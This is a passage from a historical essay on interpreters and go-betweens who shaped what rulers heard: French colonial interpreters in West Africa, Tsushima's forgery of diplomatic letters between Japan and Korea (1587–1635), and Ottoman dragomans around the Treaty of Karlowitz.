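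They lost their influence because the administration changed. The governor-general in Dakar wanted the same procedures throughout the federation, and a new governor, Frezouls, came to Guinea determined to break the power of its old officials. Meanwhile, whole villages were leaving the Futa-Jallon for British territory. In January 1905 Frezouls demoted Noirot and ordered him on a long mission to the interior. Noirot stalled while he had Boubou smuggled to Senegal, then left in March. Frezouls then invited Noirot's strongest ally among the chiefs, Alfa Yaya, to Conakry, arrested him and deported him to Dahomey (now Benin).

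With these men out of the way, Frezouls sent inspectors to the Futa-Jallon. Their main target was Hubert, by then the resident, who had five local wives and toured the countryside with an enormous retinue at the people's expense, but they also asked about his predecessors. The authorities found Boubou in Senegal, brought him back to Conakry and put him in prison, where he went short of food. He refused to testify against Noirot, fell ill and died. When Noirot returned after eight months away, he learned that Boubou had been buried the day before.

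The government suspended Noirot and sent him to France, but the investigation petered out. Most of the French press turned against Frezouls, and his superiors removed him after two years in the post. Noirot returned to work in Senegal in 1908, earned a commendation and soon retired. He insisted until his death in 1913 that Boubou had served France faithfully.

Some of this evidence is open to doubt because Frezouls wanted Noirot gone, Bademba had lost his office through the two men, and Hubert was in trouble himself when he testified. The two-year rule, rather than a quarrel over a woman, could explain Bademba's removal. But the blacksmith and Rauch made their complaints in the 1890s, when they had nothing to gain. Witnesses disagreed about whether Noirot knew what Boubou was doing or shared the proceeds, and Osborn leaves the question open.

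If Bademba was right, Boubou's private grudge helped determine who ruled the Futa-Jallon. The outcome also caused trouble for France. Most people in the Futa-Jallon regarded Baba Alimou as a usurper, so Noirot gave him ten soldiers for support, and by 1905 the soldiers were terrorising the countryside.

### Wangrin, on paper and in the records

The best-known interpreter of the period is the hero of Bâ's *The Fortunes of Wangrin*, published in French in 1973. Wangrin grows rich by playing commandants, chiefs and rival interpreters off against each other. During the First World War he runs a cattle fraud, using a careless French count as legal cover. The fraud leads to a trial in Dakar, and the count becomes his lifelong enemy.

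Bâ always denied that his book about Wangrin was a novel. He had met the real man in 1912, as a schoolboy, and had promised to tell his story. Garane accepts the book as an accurate document and cites Wangrin's granddaughter, who vouched for everything in it except the circumstances of his death. Cristofaro reports that the historian Ralph Austen searched the colonial records for the real man and concluded that he was far less corrupt than the character.

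The real man behind Wangrin used two names, Samako Niembélé and Samba Traoré. Government gazettes confirm the outline of his career. He was a teacher by 1906 and an interpreter by 1911, then worked in Upper Volta (now Burkina Faso) until he resigned in 1924 and went into business. He owned the first hotel in Bobo-Dioulasso. His crimes are less well supported, and a search of the court records in Dakar found no cattle trial. In the book the count hounds Wangrin from post to post, but the gazettes show steady promotions. Wangrin's great rival reached Bobo-Dioulasso some months after the real man resigned, so the official battles that Bâ sets there probably never happened.

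He may have hidden his crimes well. It seems more likely that Bâ attributed other men's deeds to him, since another interpreter in Bobo-Dioulasso, Bakary Kouyaté, lost his job in 1932 after accusations of theft and of taking bribes to appoint chiefs. The book is therefore good evidence of the tricks a colonial clerk had seen or heard of, but not of how many interpreters used them.

### What the administration tried

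In 1894 a senior French official argued that the government could trust interpreters completely only if they earned more than they could in trade. Between 1892 and 1910 the colonies set up official interpreter corps, with grades, pay scales and disciplinary rules. By 1914 a trainee in Guinea earned 600 francs a year and a top interpreter 3,600. Good pay gave interpreters more to lose if they were caught being dishonest, but a commandant who could not follow the conversation was unlikely to notice.

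The recruitment rules were vague. Candidates needed "perfect" morals and "sufficient" French, with exceptions for former soldiers and anyone who had done the colony exceptional service. Mopoho concludes that the profession was open to practically anybody.

Senegal had trained interpreters since 1856 at a school that people called the "school for hostages" because chiefs handed over their sons to it as a pledge of loyalty. An experienced interpreter taught there alongside the French teachers. But the school had no entrance or final examination, and officials could give pupils posts before they had finished their training.

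Each commandant had to send the governor a confidential report on his interpreter once or twice a year. These reports decided promotions and medals, and Mopoho infers from the many medals interpreters won that most reports were favourable. However, the commandants depended on their interpreters for much of what they knew about their districts.

Transfers both weakened and helped interpreters. After 1905 the administration moved its French officials regularly, which prevented partnerships as long and close as Noirot's with Boubou. But every new official needed someone to explain the district to him, and Osborn finds that interpreters kept much of their influence. Officials also transferred interpreters who had abused their position, often to avoid a public scandal, according to the historian Henri Brunschwig, whom Garane cites. A transferred interpreter lost his local connections, but nobody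 in his new post knew what he had done.

The surest way to limit interpreters' power was to communicate without them. In 1922, Guy was still urging French officials to learn the language of the country they governed. Africans had a stronger reason to learn French. When the administration forced Bâ to go to school, he told the commandant that he wanted to be able to speak to him without an interpreter. Kourouma dates interpreters' great power to the years before Africans could read, write and speak French.

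### Low rank and hostile witnesses

An interpreter's formal position was weak. He ranked below every European employee and could lose his job if he was still too ill to work after six months. The administration could lay off trainees and auxiliaries whenever money was short. Jacques Kouh Moukouri, an interpreter in French Cameroon, wrote that commandants were ashamed of needing their interpreters and so called them stupid in front of other Europeans.

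This made interpreters easy to blame. Alpha Séga had guided the explorer Joseph Gallieni, who admired his knowledge of languages but mocked him in racist terms. Later the commandant at Bakel, in Senegal, accused Séga of passing information to a rebel leader, and the French executed him as a traitor. Brunschwig could not tell from the documents what Séga had done wrong. The Frenchman who had given Boubou his power went back to work, but Boubou died in prison without being convicted.

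Many of the accusers had their own motives. Junior French officials disliked seeing an African with more influence than they had. Chiefs resented the interpreter for taking over their authority, and other African clerks wanted his job. Almost all the surviving documents come from the French side, and their writers often knew little about the people they were judging. The novelist André Gide, for instance, travelled through French Equatorial Africa with interpreters whose work he thought appalling. When he could not get an answer to a question beginning with "why", he decided that Africans could not connect cause and effect.

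Some accusations came from Africans and were supported by investigation. Ousman Fall, an interpreter in the 1880s, had so many victims that their complaints led to a judicial inquiry. It charged him in 1890 with holding his own court for profit, levying his own taxes, embezzling public money and selling free people as slaves. The governor dismissed him that August.

Mopoho found that the official gazettes name dozens of African and European employees whom the government punished for similar offences, but very few interpreters. Interpreters may have been more honest than their reputation, but quiet transfers would also have kept them off these lists, so the lists cannot show how common corruption was.

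### The British in northern Ghana

British officers had similar trouble in what is now northern Ghana. In 1910 Captain Nash complained that an "impenetrable hedge" of soldiers, constables and their wives and followers kept complaints from reaching his court. Cristofaro shows that this group was larger than the circle Osborn describes and relied more on force. Many of its members had fought or raided for slaves in the wars of the 1890s. The British used soldiers as interpreters, sometimes with one man translating into Hausa and another from Hausa into English. When officers chose a young interpreter from outside the group, he soon quit, apparently because the soldiers had blackmailed him and brought false charges against him.

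After the First World War the British moved their officers less often and required them to learn local languages. They also began employing literate African civilians, such as the mission-educated Bali Cypriani, who could translate directly into English. The hedge gradually disappeared, but the British also defined the chiefs' powers more clearly during this period, so it is hard to say which change contributed most. The interpreter Bassana Moshi, whom officials had linked to bribery over the choice of a chief, kept his influence longer than most. In 1933, after almost twenty years in the job, he asked to keep a carbine because people were still threatening him.

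## Envoys who deceived both courts: Japan, Korea and China, 1587 to 1635

The governments of China, Korea and Japan all used classical Chinese for official letters, so they had less trouble with language than the French commandants, who could not follow what their interpreters said. But Korea and Japan had little direct contact. Most messages between them passed through Tsushima, a poor island about 50 kilometres from the Korean coast, whose lords, the Sō family, lived by trading with Korea.

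In 1587 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, the warlord then unifying Japan, made the Sō his vassals and told them to obtain the Korean king's submission. Korea was a loyal tributary of Ming China and would have refused, so the Sō asked it for a friendly embassy instead. When the embassy came in 1590, Hideyoshi took it for a tribute mission. Craig explains in *Visions of China, Korea, and Japan in the East Asian War 1592-1598* that the Sō filtered messages in both directions because their trade depended on offending neither side. In 1592 Hideyoshi sent nearly 160,000 men to conquer China by way of Korea, and he regarded the Koreans who resisted as rebellious vassals.

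### Konishi Yukinaga and Shen Weijing

Konishi Yukinaga, a Christian from a merchant family, commanded the Japanese vanguard. He had a stake in peace with Korea because his son-in-law, Sō Yoshitoshi, was lord of Tsushima. Early in 1593 a Chinese army drove him out of Pyongyang with heavy artillery, which the Japanese did not have. After the Chinese then lost a battle near Seoul and ran short of supplies, both sides preferred to talk.

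Shen Weijing, a self-styled expert on Japan, negotiated for China. The minister of war, Shi Xing, listened to his advice. According to *De cómo vio Taico los embajadores de la China* (Marino and González Bolado, 2022), nobody now knows what powers Beijing gave him.

In June 1593 Hideyoshi met Chinese envoys at his base in Kyushu and set out his conditions. Konishi and Shen knew that Beijing would never accept them, and each reported selectively.

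| | Hideyoshi's terms, June 1593 | What Beijing heard | What Beijing granted, December 1594 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | A daughter of the Chinese emperor in marriage, and oaths of friendship between the two governments | He wished to become the emperor's vassal | The title of king of Japan, as a vassal |
| Trade | Renewal of the old official trade | He wanted to send tribute missions, which carried a limited right to trade | No trade |
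| Korea | Half the country, with a prince and senior officials as hostages | The title and the missions would satisfy him | No territory: his whole army had to leave and never attack again |

Konishi sent a retainer, Naitō Joan, to Beijing to speak for Hideyoshi. The Chinese wanted a written surrender first. According to *Bunroku no Yaku*, a history of the war on the travel site Tabi Samurai Japan, Konishi forged one. Marino and González Bolado do not describe this letter, but they also report that Konishi used forged documents against his own government. Naitō probably knew what he was agreeing to, since he later translated Chinese books into Japanese while in exile in the Philippines. Some Japanese historians, however, have suggested that the Chinese court tricked him because he could not read Chinese.

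The two negotiators told the Koreans nothing, although the war was in their country. Kim's *Contacts between Korean and Japanese Frontline Commanders during the Imjin War* describes how Korea opened its own channels. In 1594 it sent the Buddhist monk Yujŏng three times to Katō Kiyomasa, Konishi's rival among the Japanese generals, to find out about the talks and encourage his opposition to them. Kiyomasa was a useful source because he wanted Konishi to fail. But Korea had opposed the talks from the start, which probably made its warnings to Beijing easy to discount.

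A Chinese embassy reached Pusan, on Korea's south coast, in late 1595. Its leader heard a rumour that Hideyoshi would not accept the title, and fled by night. His deputy went on to Japan with Shen. An earthquake had wrecked the hall Hideyoshi had built to receive them, so they met him at Osaka castle in the autumn of 1596. The Portuguese Jesuit Luís Fróis describes a cheerful ceremony in an account from that December, which Marino and González Bolado analyse. Hideyoshi sat level with the ambassador, took the emperor's letter and went out to put on the Chinese robes that came with it.

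Afterwards Hideyoshi sent monks to ask whether the ambassadors wanted anything else. They asked him to demolish his forts in Korea, withdraw the garrisons and forgive the Koreans. Fróis writes that Hideyoshi shouted and sweated until steam rose from his head. He expelled the Chinese and Korean envoys and ordered a second invasion.

Historians disagree about why Hideyoshi was so angry. In the usual version, Konishi begged the monk who was to read out the emperor's letter to soften it. The monk refused, and Hideyoshi realised that he had become a vassal. Marino and González Bolado accept this, and suspect that Fróis left the scene out to protect Konishi, a fellow Christian. Craig traces the story to a later Japanese history, whose author could not believe that a self-respecting Japanese ruler would accept such a title. That author had reworked a Chinese book, which drew on a report by the Korean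 ambassador, Hwang Shin. In his diary, Hwang describes an outburst several days after the investiture, when Hideyoshi was angry about the withdrawal and complained that Korea had obstructed the talks, sent its ambassadors late and failed to send a prince.

Craig's version is better supported, because Hwang and Fróis both wrote at the time and agree on the order of events. But Hwang never met Hideyoshi, and heard about the outburst from Yanagawa Shigenobu, a retainer of the Sō who had good reason to blame Korean rudeness rather than a deception by his own side. Craig's version also fits better with Hideyoshi's treatment of Konishi, whom he abused but still gave a command in the second invasion. That would be surprising if Hideyoshi had just caught Konishi making him a vassal.

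In both versions, the deception was bound to fail over Korea. The courts in Beijing and Osaka could understand a title differently, perhaps for years, but the garrisons had to either stay or leave. The Sō's earlier lie did damage here too, since Hideyoshi was demanding obedience from a king who had never submitted to him.

The Chinese court executed Shen. It also imprisoned Shi Xing, who died in 1599 (Sun 2020, *Myth and History*). About 140,000 Japanese troops took part in the new invasion, which ended only after Hideyoshi died in 1598.

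Konishi and Shen had at least reduced the fighting for three years, and tens of thousands of Japanese soldiers had gone home. If both rulers had known the truth in 1593, they would probably have gone on fighting, but this is less certain by 1596. Craig thinks Hideyoshi was readier to compromise than his original terms suggest, and much of his anger was about gestures that Korea had not made. If a prince's visit might have satisfied him, the envoys did real harm by hiding how much he cared about it.

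### What the Sō changed

The war ruined Tsushima's trade. *Korean Missions to Tokugawa Japan*, a text from Japan's transport and tourism ministry (MLIT), calls the effect on the island devastating. From 1599 Sō Yoshitoshi and Yanagawa Shigenobu tried to win Korea over by returning captives, and also warned that Japan might invade again. Meanwhile, Tokugawa Ieyasu won control of Japan and became shogun, its military ruler, in 1603.

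In 1604 Korea sent Yujŏng to Tsushima with a letter that allowed the islanders some trade at Pusan. Cheng (2022), in *Diplomacy and Kingship*, compares the copy in the Sō family's archive with the version the family gave the shogunate, and finds that they had cut five passages. These covered the permission to trade, the return of captives, Tsushima's threat to call on the shogunate's forces, and related parts of the negotiations. The historian Araki Kazunori had drawn attention to a sentence that the Sō seemed to have added, but the cuts matter more because they kept Ieyasu from learning that Tsushima was using his army as a threat and had already been rewarded with trade. The shogunate did not find out about the permission until 1635.

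Korea was also selective in what it told China, which expected to hear in advance about any dealings with Japan. The Korean envoy to Beijing in 1604 carried a long document that mentioned the Pusan trade, but in person he talked about the danger from Japan and asked for a Chinese officer to help train Korean troops. The Chinese refused to send the officer and paid little attention to the trade. Later, when Tsushima asked for more ships or for passage to China, Korean officials replied that they could do nothing without Beijing's approval.

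A full peace required letters between the two rulers, and neither wanted to write first. In 1606 Korea insisted that Ieyasu write first, since Japan had started the war. It also demanded the men who had desecrated its royal tombs. Writing first would have looked like an admission of defeat, but within months Tsushima delivered a letter in Ieyasu's name, along with two prisoners. Historians disagree about whether the Sō invented the letter or rewrote a real one. The prisoners were convicts from Tsushima. The Koreans doubted both the letter and the prisoners, but they executed the men and sent an embassy to Japan in 1607.

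The embassy brought the Korean king's reply, which would have revealed that someone had already written to him on Japan's behalf. The Sō therefore replaced it with a letter that appeared to open the correspondence. The forgery survives in the Kyoto University Museum, according to SamuraiWiki's *Yanagawa Affair*. Each ruler could now believe that the other had approached him first. An Ottoman interpreter is supposed to have arranged a similar deception before the peace talks at Karlowitz in 1699.

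Titles were a more lasting problem. The Korean king wanted to correspond with an equal, which meant another king. The shogun avoided that title because in East Asia a king usually held his rank from the Chinese emperor, and Japan had an emperor of its own. In 1617 Ieyasu's son Hidetada signed a letter as "Minamoto Hidetada of Japan". The Sō added the character for "king" before sending the letter on to Korea, and made a similar change in 1624.

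Dating a letter by a Chinese emperor's reign also implied respect for his authority. The letter of 1606 carried a Chinese reign year, which Ieyasu was unlikely to have used. The date made him look to the Koreans like a ruler who accepted the China-centred order, as they did.

In 1609 Korea agreed to let Tsushima send twenty ships a year, each carrying a document with the Sō lord's seal. The first sailed in 1611. Korean embassies visited the shogun again in 1617 and 1624.

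### The Yanagawa affair

A quarrel inside Tsushima exposed the domain's forgery of state letters. The Yanagawa were the Sō's leading retainers, but they also held land directly from the shogun and had their own licence to trade with Korea. Shigenobu's grandson, Yanagawa Shigeoki, wanted to serve the shogun alone. In 1631 he and his lord, Yoshitoshi's son Sō Yoshinari, accused each other before the shogunate. The case dragged on until late 1634, when Shigeoki revealed the forgeries.

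The shogunate stopped all traffic with Korea until the trial ended. The shogun, Ieyasu's grandson Iemitsu, personally questioned Yoshinari. He asked where the forged letters and seal had come from, whether Yoshinari's father had forged letters, and how a lord could know nothing of his subordinates' crimes. In 1635 Iemitsu acquitted Yoshinari and restored his right to trade. He banished Shigeoki to Tsugaru, in the far north of Japan's main island, where Shigeoki died in 1684.

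The trial record cannot show whether Yoshinari was innocent. It comes from the Sō family's own library and contains none of Shigeoki's testimony, as Shim notes in *Early Modern Korea-Japan Relation Reference*, a review of the record's Korean translation. According to SamuraiWiki, the family was clearly complicit. Yoshinari was a small child in 1607, but he had been lord for nine years when Tsushima altered the letter of 1624.

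The shogunate often punished lords who could not control their vassals, so a full acquittal was rare. Iemitsu acquitted Yoshinari but ordered him to bring another embassy from Korea that year or the next. The need for that embassy probably explains the verdict. Shim describes the embassies as visible foreign approval of Tokugawa rule, and only the Sō could arrange one. Korea had granted its trade to them by name, so a new lord would have had to start again. A conviction would also have cast doubt on the three embassies the shogunate had already received, and siding with Shigeoki might have encouraged retainers elsewhere to denounce their lords.

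Yoshinari himself then asked for a shogunate official to oversee the letters, and had to press for four months before he got full instructions. Learned Zen monks would take turns drafting Tsushima's letters to Korea, on a salary of 100 *koku* of rice (about 18,000 litres). The shogunate had to approve every letter, and the monks kept a copy. The shogunate also gave the shogun a new title for foreign correspondence, *taikun* or "great prince", which avoided the word "king".

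These checks dealt with the written forgeries by letting the shogunate inspect Tsushima's letters. They did much less about what was said in person, because the shogunate still relied on Tsushima's men to interpret and do the daily bargaining at Pusan.

### Were the rulers harmed?

Both governments were better off with the agreement than without one. Korea recovered some of its captives and had a peaceful neighbour, and the shogun got his embassies. Korea sent twelve in all, the last in 1811, according to MLIT.

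It is harder to judge whether the forgeries distorted the agreement, but they probably did not push the basic terms of peace far from what both sides wanted. By 1636 the shogunate knew about the forgeries and still wanted an embassy. Korea sent one that year and accepted the new title. An honest compromise was therefore possible by then, though it may not have been in 1607, when the war had been over for only nine years and each side was still waiting for the other to write.

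In trade, however, the Sō used the courts' lack of information for their own benefit. Korea reopened Pusan partly because it feared another invasion, a fear Tsushima had encouraged. Ieyasu did not know that the Sō had already gained from the messages they carried for him.

The shogun was also harmed in a way that the terms did not show. For almost thirty years, Korea had letters in which he appeared to call himself a king and to have asked for peace first. This mattered because his new dynasty used foreign embassies to prove its right to rule. He had no chance to object. The American government, by contrast, was able to read the treaty that its envoy Nicholas Trist signed with Mexico in 1848 after it had recalled him, and could have rejected it.

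The Koreans executed the two convicts for desecrating the tombs, although both men denied it and the court itself doubted their guilt.

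## Dragomans in Ottoman Istanbul

Tsushima's lords could forge letters because the Japanese and Korean courts hardly ever met. In Istanbul, the Ottoman capital, European ambassadors lived just across the harbour from the sultan's palace, but few of them knew Turkish, and few Ottoman Turks learned a European language. So both sides relied on interpreters known as dragomans, from *tercüman*, the Turkish word for interpreter.

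An embassy dragoman worked for a European ambassador. The Dragoman of the Porte, or Grand Dragoman, worked for the Ottoman government, which Europeans called the Porte. In principle each represented his employer, but many embassy dragomans were the sultan's subjects, and foreign courts regularly offered the Grand Dragoman money.

### In the audience chamber

In 1677 the French ambassador, the marquis de Nointel, visited the grand vizier, Kara Mustafa Pasha, who ran the government for the sultan, and found his stool on the floor instead of the raised platform. He had his dragoman order it moved up, a page brought it down, and Nointel carried it back himself and sat on it. The vizier, who was in the next room, sent for the French dragoman and told him to make his master move. The dragoman trembled as he delivered the message, and Nointel told him to be quiet. The vizier then sent his own dragoman,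 Alexander Mavrocordatos, a close friend of Nointel's, but he could not calm the ambassador.

A dragoman with a home and family in Istanbul had good reason to fear angering Ottoman officials, since he would still live there after his employer left. It was often safest to soften what the ambassador said. Dragomans also drafted petitions in the form that Ottoman offices expected, collected news, and often saw officials without the ambassador. One eighteenth-century Venetian ambassador called dragomans "the tongue that speaks, the ear that hears, the eye that sees".

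The Grand Dragoman softened speeches too. Miović (2023), in *Alexander Mavrocordatos Exaporite, Grand Dragoman and Secret Adviser to the Porte*, follows him through a long dispute between the vizier Kara Mustafa and Ragusa (now Dubrovnik), a small republic that paid the sultan tribute. At an audience in 1680, the Ragusan envoy Rafael Gozze assured the vizier that his countrymen were obedient. Kara Mustafa was already furious at their disobedience, so Mavrocordatos did not translate the remark. Gozze noticed and signalled to his own dragoman to translate it, but Mavrocordatos stopped him. Modern codes of neutrality would forbid this, though Gozze was probably lucky that the remark went untranslated. A second interpreter could protect an envoy only if he was willing to contradict the first in front of the vizier.

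Mavrocordatos had done more than interpret in the earlier stages of the quarrel. Kara Mustafa accused the Ragusans of overcharging Bosnian merchants and at one point demanded 2,150,000 thalers. Mavrocordatos put up the Ragusan ambassadors in his house, told them what the vizier and his officials had decided, worked out their answers with them and delivered those answers to the Porte. He offered to lend them 5,000 thalers, and with two senior officials he persuaded Kara Mustafa to lower the demand, which stood at 150,000 thalers in early 1678.

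He also told the ambassadors that pleading poverty would not help, and that Ragusa should sell whatever it could, even cattle and furniture. The Ragusan senate ignored him and went on pleading poverty. The vizier threw the ambassadors into a dungeon, and one of their colleagues died in a fortress, but in late 1679 the two sides settled on 70,000. If the Ragusans had taken that advice, they would have paid about twice as much.

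Miović is certain that Mavrocordatos did not do this for money. Over several years the Ragusans gave him some satin, sugar and a small barrel of wine, along with carefully selected news of Christian Europe, which he valued highly. But his job was to get both sides to agree on a sum quickly, which gave him a reason to press whichever side seemed more likely to give way. He would have seen this pressure as kindness.

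### Protection, families and the sale of status

*The Dragoman Renaissance* (Rothman, 2021) covers the embassy dragomans between about 1550 and 1730 and includes a chapter on how they built dynasties. Many came from a small group of Catholic families in Pera, the district where the embassies stood. These families intermarried, and their sons learned the work at home. A new ambassador relied on his interpreter's memory, much as a new commandant did in French West Africa.

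Besides their salaries, an embassy's dragomans had legal privileges under the capitulations, the agreements that allowed Europeans to trade in the empire. They were exempt from taxes that other non-Muslim subjects had to pay, and they had some protection in the courts. The sultan confirmed each man's status with a certificate called a *berat*. In the eighteenth century ambassadors sold many of these certificates to Greek, Armenian and Jewish merchants, who wanted the tax exemption and the ambassador's protection but never worked as interpreters.

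The sales gave the ambassadors a personal stake in privileges they were supposed to manage for their governments. The sultan lost revenue and some control over his richest traders. Around 1800, Selim III's government responded by selling similar privileges directly to non-Muslim merchants.

### The Grand Dragoman

Ottoman governments had employed interpreters since at least the early sixteenth century, many of them converts to Islam. In 1661 the grand vizier Fazıl Ahmed Pasha made his physician, Panagiotis Nikousios, chief interpreter. Nikousios, a Greek Christian who had studied at Padua, had been translating for the Austrian embassy and for a time did both jobs. Hamilton, in a review of *The Dragoman Renaissance*, writes that an Italian traveller who called on Nikousios ten years later found him reclining on a carpet in a magnificent pavilion, reading Aristotle's *Ethics*.

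Mavrocordatos, another physician trained in Italy, succeeded him in 1673 and held the post, with interruptions, until he died in 1709. About twenty grand viziers served in that time. After him the post stayed almost entirely within a few families, known as Phanariots after Phanar, the Greek quarter of Istanbul. They were rich and well educated, and they knew European politics at a time when the empire increasingly had to negotiate with its neighbours instead of dictating to them.

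A Grand Dragoman could grow a beard, ride a horse and wear ermine, which the government denied to other Christians. Only the grand vizier's court could try him. He, his sons and twenty of his staff paid no tax. From 1711 he could also hope to become prince of Moldavia or Wallachia, two Ottoman vassal states in what is now Romania and Moldova. Pippidi (2016) attributes this change partly to the viziers' distrust of native princes and partly to Mavrocordatos's influence. Mavrocordatos's son Nicholas, who had stood in for him as Grand Dragoman, was the first of the family to rule there.

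Thirty-one princes from eleven families ruled the two countries in the next hundred and ten years. A new prince usually paid for the appointment with borrowed money, then taxed his subjects to repay it. Families therefore treated the interpreter's post as an investment. Matthew Ghica bought it in 1751, when he was very young and had no experience, and his father lent him the Swedish embassy's dragoman as an assistant. Ghica became a prince within two years.

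A Grand Dragoman who hoped for a throne had a strong reason to please anyone who might help him get one, including foreign ambassadors. Scarlat Callimachi became prince of Moldavia in 1806 after doing favours for the French mission. The next year, under pressure from Britain, the Ottomans beheaded Alexandros Soutzos for allegedly leaking secret agreements to the same mission. In 1812 Demetrios Mourouzis negotiated peace with Russia, and the Ottomans executed him after Napoleon protested. Some of these men may have been guilty, but an interpreter was also a convenient person to blame when the government wanted to disown a policy.

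Foreign money did not always buy much. The French king more than once granted Mavrocordatos an annual payment, then stopped it because Mavrocordatos delivered less than France expected. Miović adds that sultans and viziers generally knew about these arrangements and used them to pass warnings and false information to the Europeans. A French ambassador who paid for Ottoman secrets could not easily tell whether the Ottoman government had meant him to receive them.

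### Mavrocordatos and the peace of Karlowitz

After Kara Mustafa's siege of Vienna failed in 1683, the sultan had him executed, and the next vizier imprisoned Mavrocordatos. The Ottomans fought on against the Habsburg emperor Leopold I, Poland, Venice and later Russia until January 1699, when the war ended with a treaty signed at Karlowitz, now Sremski Karlovci in Serbia. The senior Ottoman envoy was Rami Mehmed, the head of the chancery. He knew no European language, as Rubicon's *The 1699 Treaty of Karlowitz* explains, so Mavrocordatos did most of the talking.

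Mavrocordatos is said to have brought about the talks by telling each side that the other had asked for peace. The story is hard to trace to anyone who was there, but it is at least plausible, because both governments wanted to stop fighting and worried about how it would look. Leopold was anxious about France, and the Ottomans had just lost badly at Zenta in September 1697.

His surviving letters from an earlier round of talks show more of how he worked. *Seeking Peace in the Midst of War* (Poulios 2024, in Greek) examines the negotiations of 1685, when the Porte communicated with its enemies partly through Mihály Apafi, the prince of Transylvania. Mavrocordatos had just left prison and had not yet regained his post. In January he asked Apafi to send him news of the talks in the strictest secrecy because, he said, everyone despised the current interpreter, Sefer Agha. The Porte reinstated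 Mavrocordatos that April.

Apafi kept asking what terms the Ottomans wanted, but Mavrocordatos never told him. Mavrocordatos instead wrote that war exhausted other states but made the Ottoman Empire stronger, and that the sultan would never accept a peace that damaged his honour. Meanwhile, the grand vizier was privately complaining of endless difficulty finding men and money. In September the sultan ordered his commander to make peace that year by any means, and said he was willing to abandon his Hungarian ally Imre Thököly.

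Mavrocordatos did mislead the other side, but in the opposite way to the one in the story, by concealing how badly his own government wanted peace. That was part of his job as its representative, and his superiors knew the truth. Apafi behaved more like the story's go-between. He warned Mavrocordatos that the allies were making vast preparations for war and "secretly" warned the emperor that the Ottomans were doing the same, presumably to frighten both into talking. He was also negotiating a separate peace for himself. The talks failed because the allies were winning and the pope was offering the emperor money to keep fighting.

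In the winter of 1697–98, Mavrocordatos held the first discussions with William Paget, the English ambassador, who was acting as a mediator. Gounaris (2012), in *The Turks Are Like Women; quidquid volunt, valde volunt*, finds that both men understood the military balance and the geography perfectly well, but that their negotiating habits, personal strategies and political needs at home prevented an early agreement.

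The Porte did not depend on Mavrocordatos alone for its decision, either. On 10 January 1698 the grand vizier, other senior ministers, the chief religious authority and the khan of the Tatars debated for three or four hours before deciding to negotiate and to turn to Paget. That spring, as Poulios (2022) recounts, a French nobleman travelling with the Ottoman army came to the vizier's tent and offered the French king's mediation. The vizier also wrote directly to the king of England, and the emperor's minister sent written terms through the Dutch mediator.

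Mavrocordatos may still have told the vizier that Leopold was eager for peace, which would have been true, and told Paget that the sultan was indifferent to it. But he could not have invented a request for peace and kept it secret for a year, as the Sō had done, because the two sides had too many other ways of hearing from each other. *The Congress of Carlowitz (1698/99)* (Poulios, 2025) also argues that Europeans and Ottomans shared most of their customs of peacemaking, which would have made the congress easier for Rami Mehmed to follow than his lack of languages suggests.

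The treaty mostly left each side with the land its army held. The empire lost most of Hungary, but Petrović and Mijatović (2025), in *Treaty of Karlowitz*, count this as a modest success for a defeated power. The sultan gave both envoys sable furs. Leopold gave Mavrocordatos 50,000 piastres (the same coin as the kuruş) and a collection of Byzantine chronicles. The money was more than a year's pay for the Grand Dragoman, whose salary is usually put at 47,000 kuruş.

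Such a gift from the enemy would be damning if the terms looked generous to the emperor. But the position of the front line had determined most of the terms before Mavrocordatos arrived, so he had little land to give away. During a revolt in 1703, rioters accused him of betraying the empire at Karlowitz and called for his death. According to *Alexander Mavrokordatos the Exaporite*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, he went into hiding and the government confiscated his property, but the next sultan restored him to office. Rami Mehmed, by then grand vizier, fell from power in the same revolt and eventually died in prison on Rhodes. Rami had been much more exposed than Mavrocordatos, though it probably helped Mavrocordatos that he was hard to replace.

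### Governments train their own interpreters

European governments tried to end their dependence on local families by training interpreters themselves. In 1551 Venice began sending young men to live in its ambassador's house in Istanbul and learn Turkish. France began sending boys to study with Capuchin friars in the empire in 1669. Maria Theresa founded the Oriental Academy in Vienna in 1754. Britain relied for generations on local families such as the Pisanis, and did not set up regular training for its consular service in the region until 1877.

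This bypass was slow because a boy needed years of study before he could interpret for a vizier. Local families also got their own sons into the Venetian scheme. When the bypass worked, the ambassador got an interpreter whom the sultan could not tax or punish as a subject, and who had less reason to soften an unwelcome message. The ambassador trusted a Frenchman's loyalty more than that of a Catholic from Pera, but if he knew no Turkish, he could not check either man's translation.

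The Ottomans kept their Greek interpreters until Greeks rose in revolt in 1821. The government then beheaded the Grand Dragoman, Constantine Mourouzis, on suspicion of disloyalty, and dismissed and exiled his successor the following year. Foreign letters piled up unanswered because hardly any Muslim official could read them. To deal with them, the government turned to teachers such as Yahya Efendi and Ishak Efendi, both converts to Islam, and created a Translation Office to train Muslim Turks in foreign languages.

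The Ottoman Translation Office was minor at first. In 1832, the army of Egypt's rebellious governor defeated the Ottomans at Konya. The sultan needed help from the European powers, and people who could write to them in French became valuable. Salaries in the office rose, and it supplied most of the staff for new Ottoman embassies in Europe. Âli Pasha and Fuad Pasha both worked there as young men and later became grand viziers.

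The power that came with knowing languages had therefore passed from Greek families to a new group of Muslim officials. Even so, the government was better protected than before, because it had many translators, no single family controlled them, and a minister who doubted one translator could ask another.

### Influence without fraud

Dragomans also shaped how Europeans understood the Ottoman Empire. They wrote reports and compiled dictionaries. François Meninski, who interpreted for the Polish and then the Habsburg government, published a huge dictionary of Turkish, Arabic and Persian in Vienna in 1680. Rothman argues that dragomans studied the empire together with members of the Ottoman elite, and that their work grew into Orientalism, the European scholarly study of the East. Because Ottoman courtiers had a large part in what the dragomans learned, Rothman argues, Europeans did not simply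 impose their own ideas on a passive Orient.

An interpreter can have this kind of influence without lying. Rami Mehmed's title, *reis ül-küttab*, literally means chief of the scribes. A dragoman who translated it as "foreign minister" would have helped a reader in Paris know whom to write to, but the reader might also have imagined a foreign ministry, which the Ottomans did not create until 1836. Leaving the title in Turkish would have made the empire seem stranger than it was. Either choice, repeated in enough letters and dictionaries, could affect what an ambassador expected before a meeting.

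An interpreter's influence is much harder to detect than a forged letter, because there is no original to compare it with. Governments did not remove this influence by training their own interpreters. Joseph von Hammer-Purgstall studied at the Oriental Academy in Vienna and served as an interpreter in Istanbul, then wrote a ten-volume history of the Ottoman Empire that European readers relied on for generations.

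## Hong merchants and compradors in the China trade

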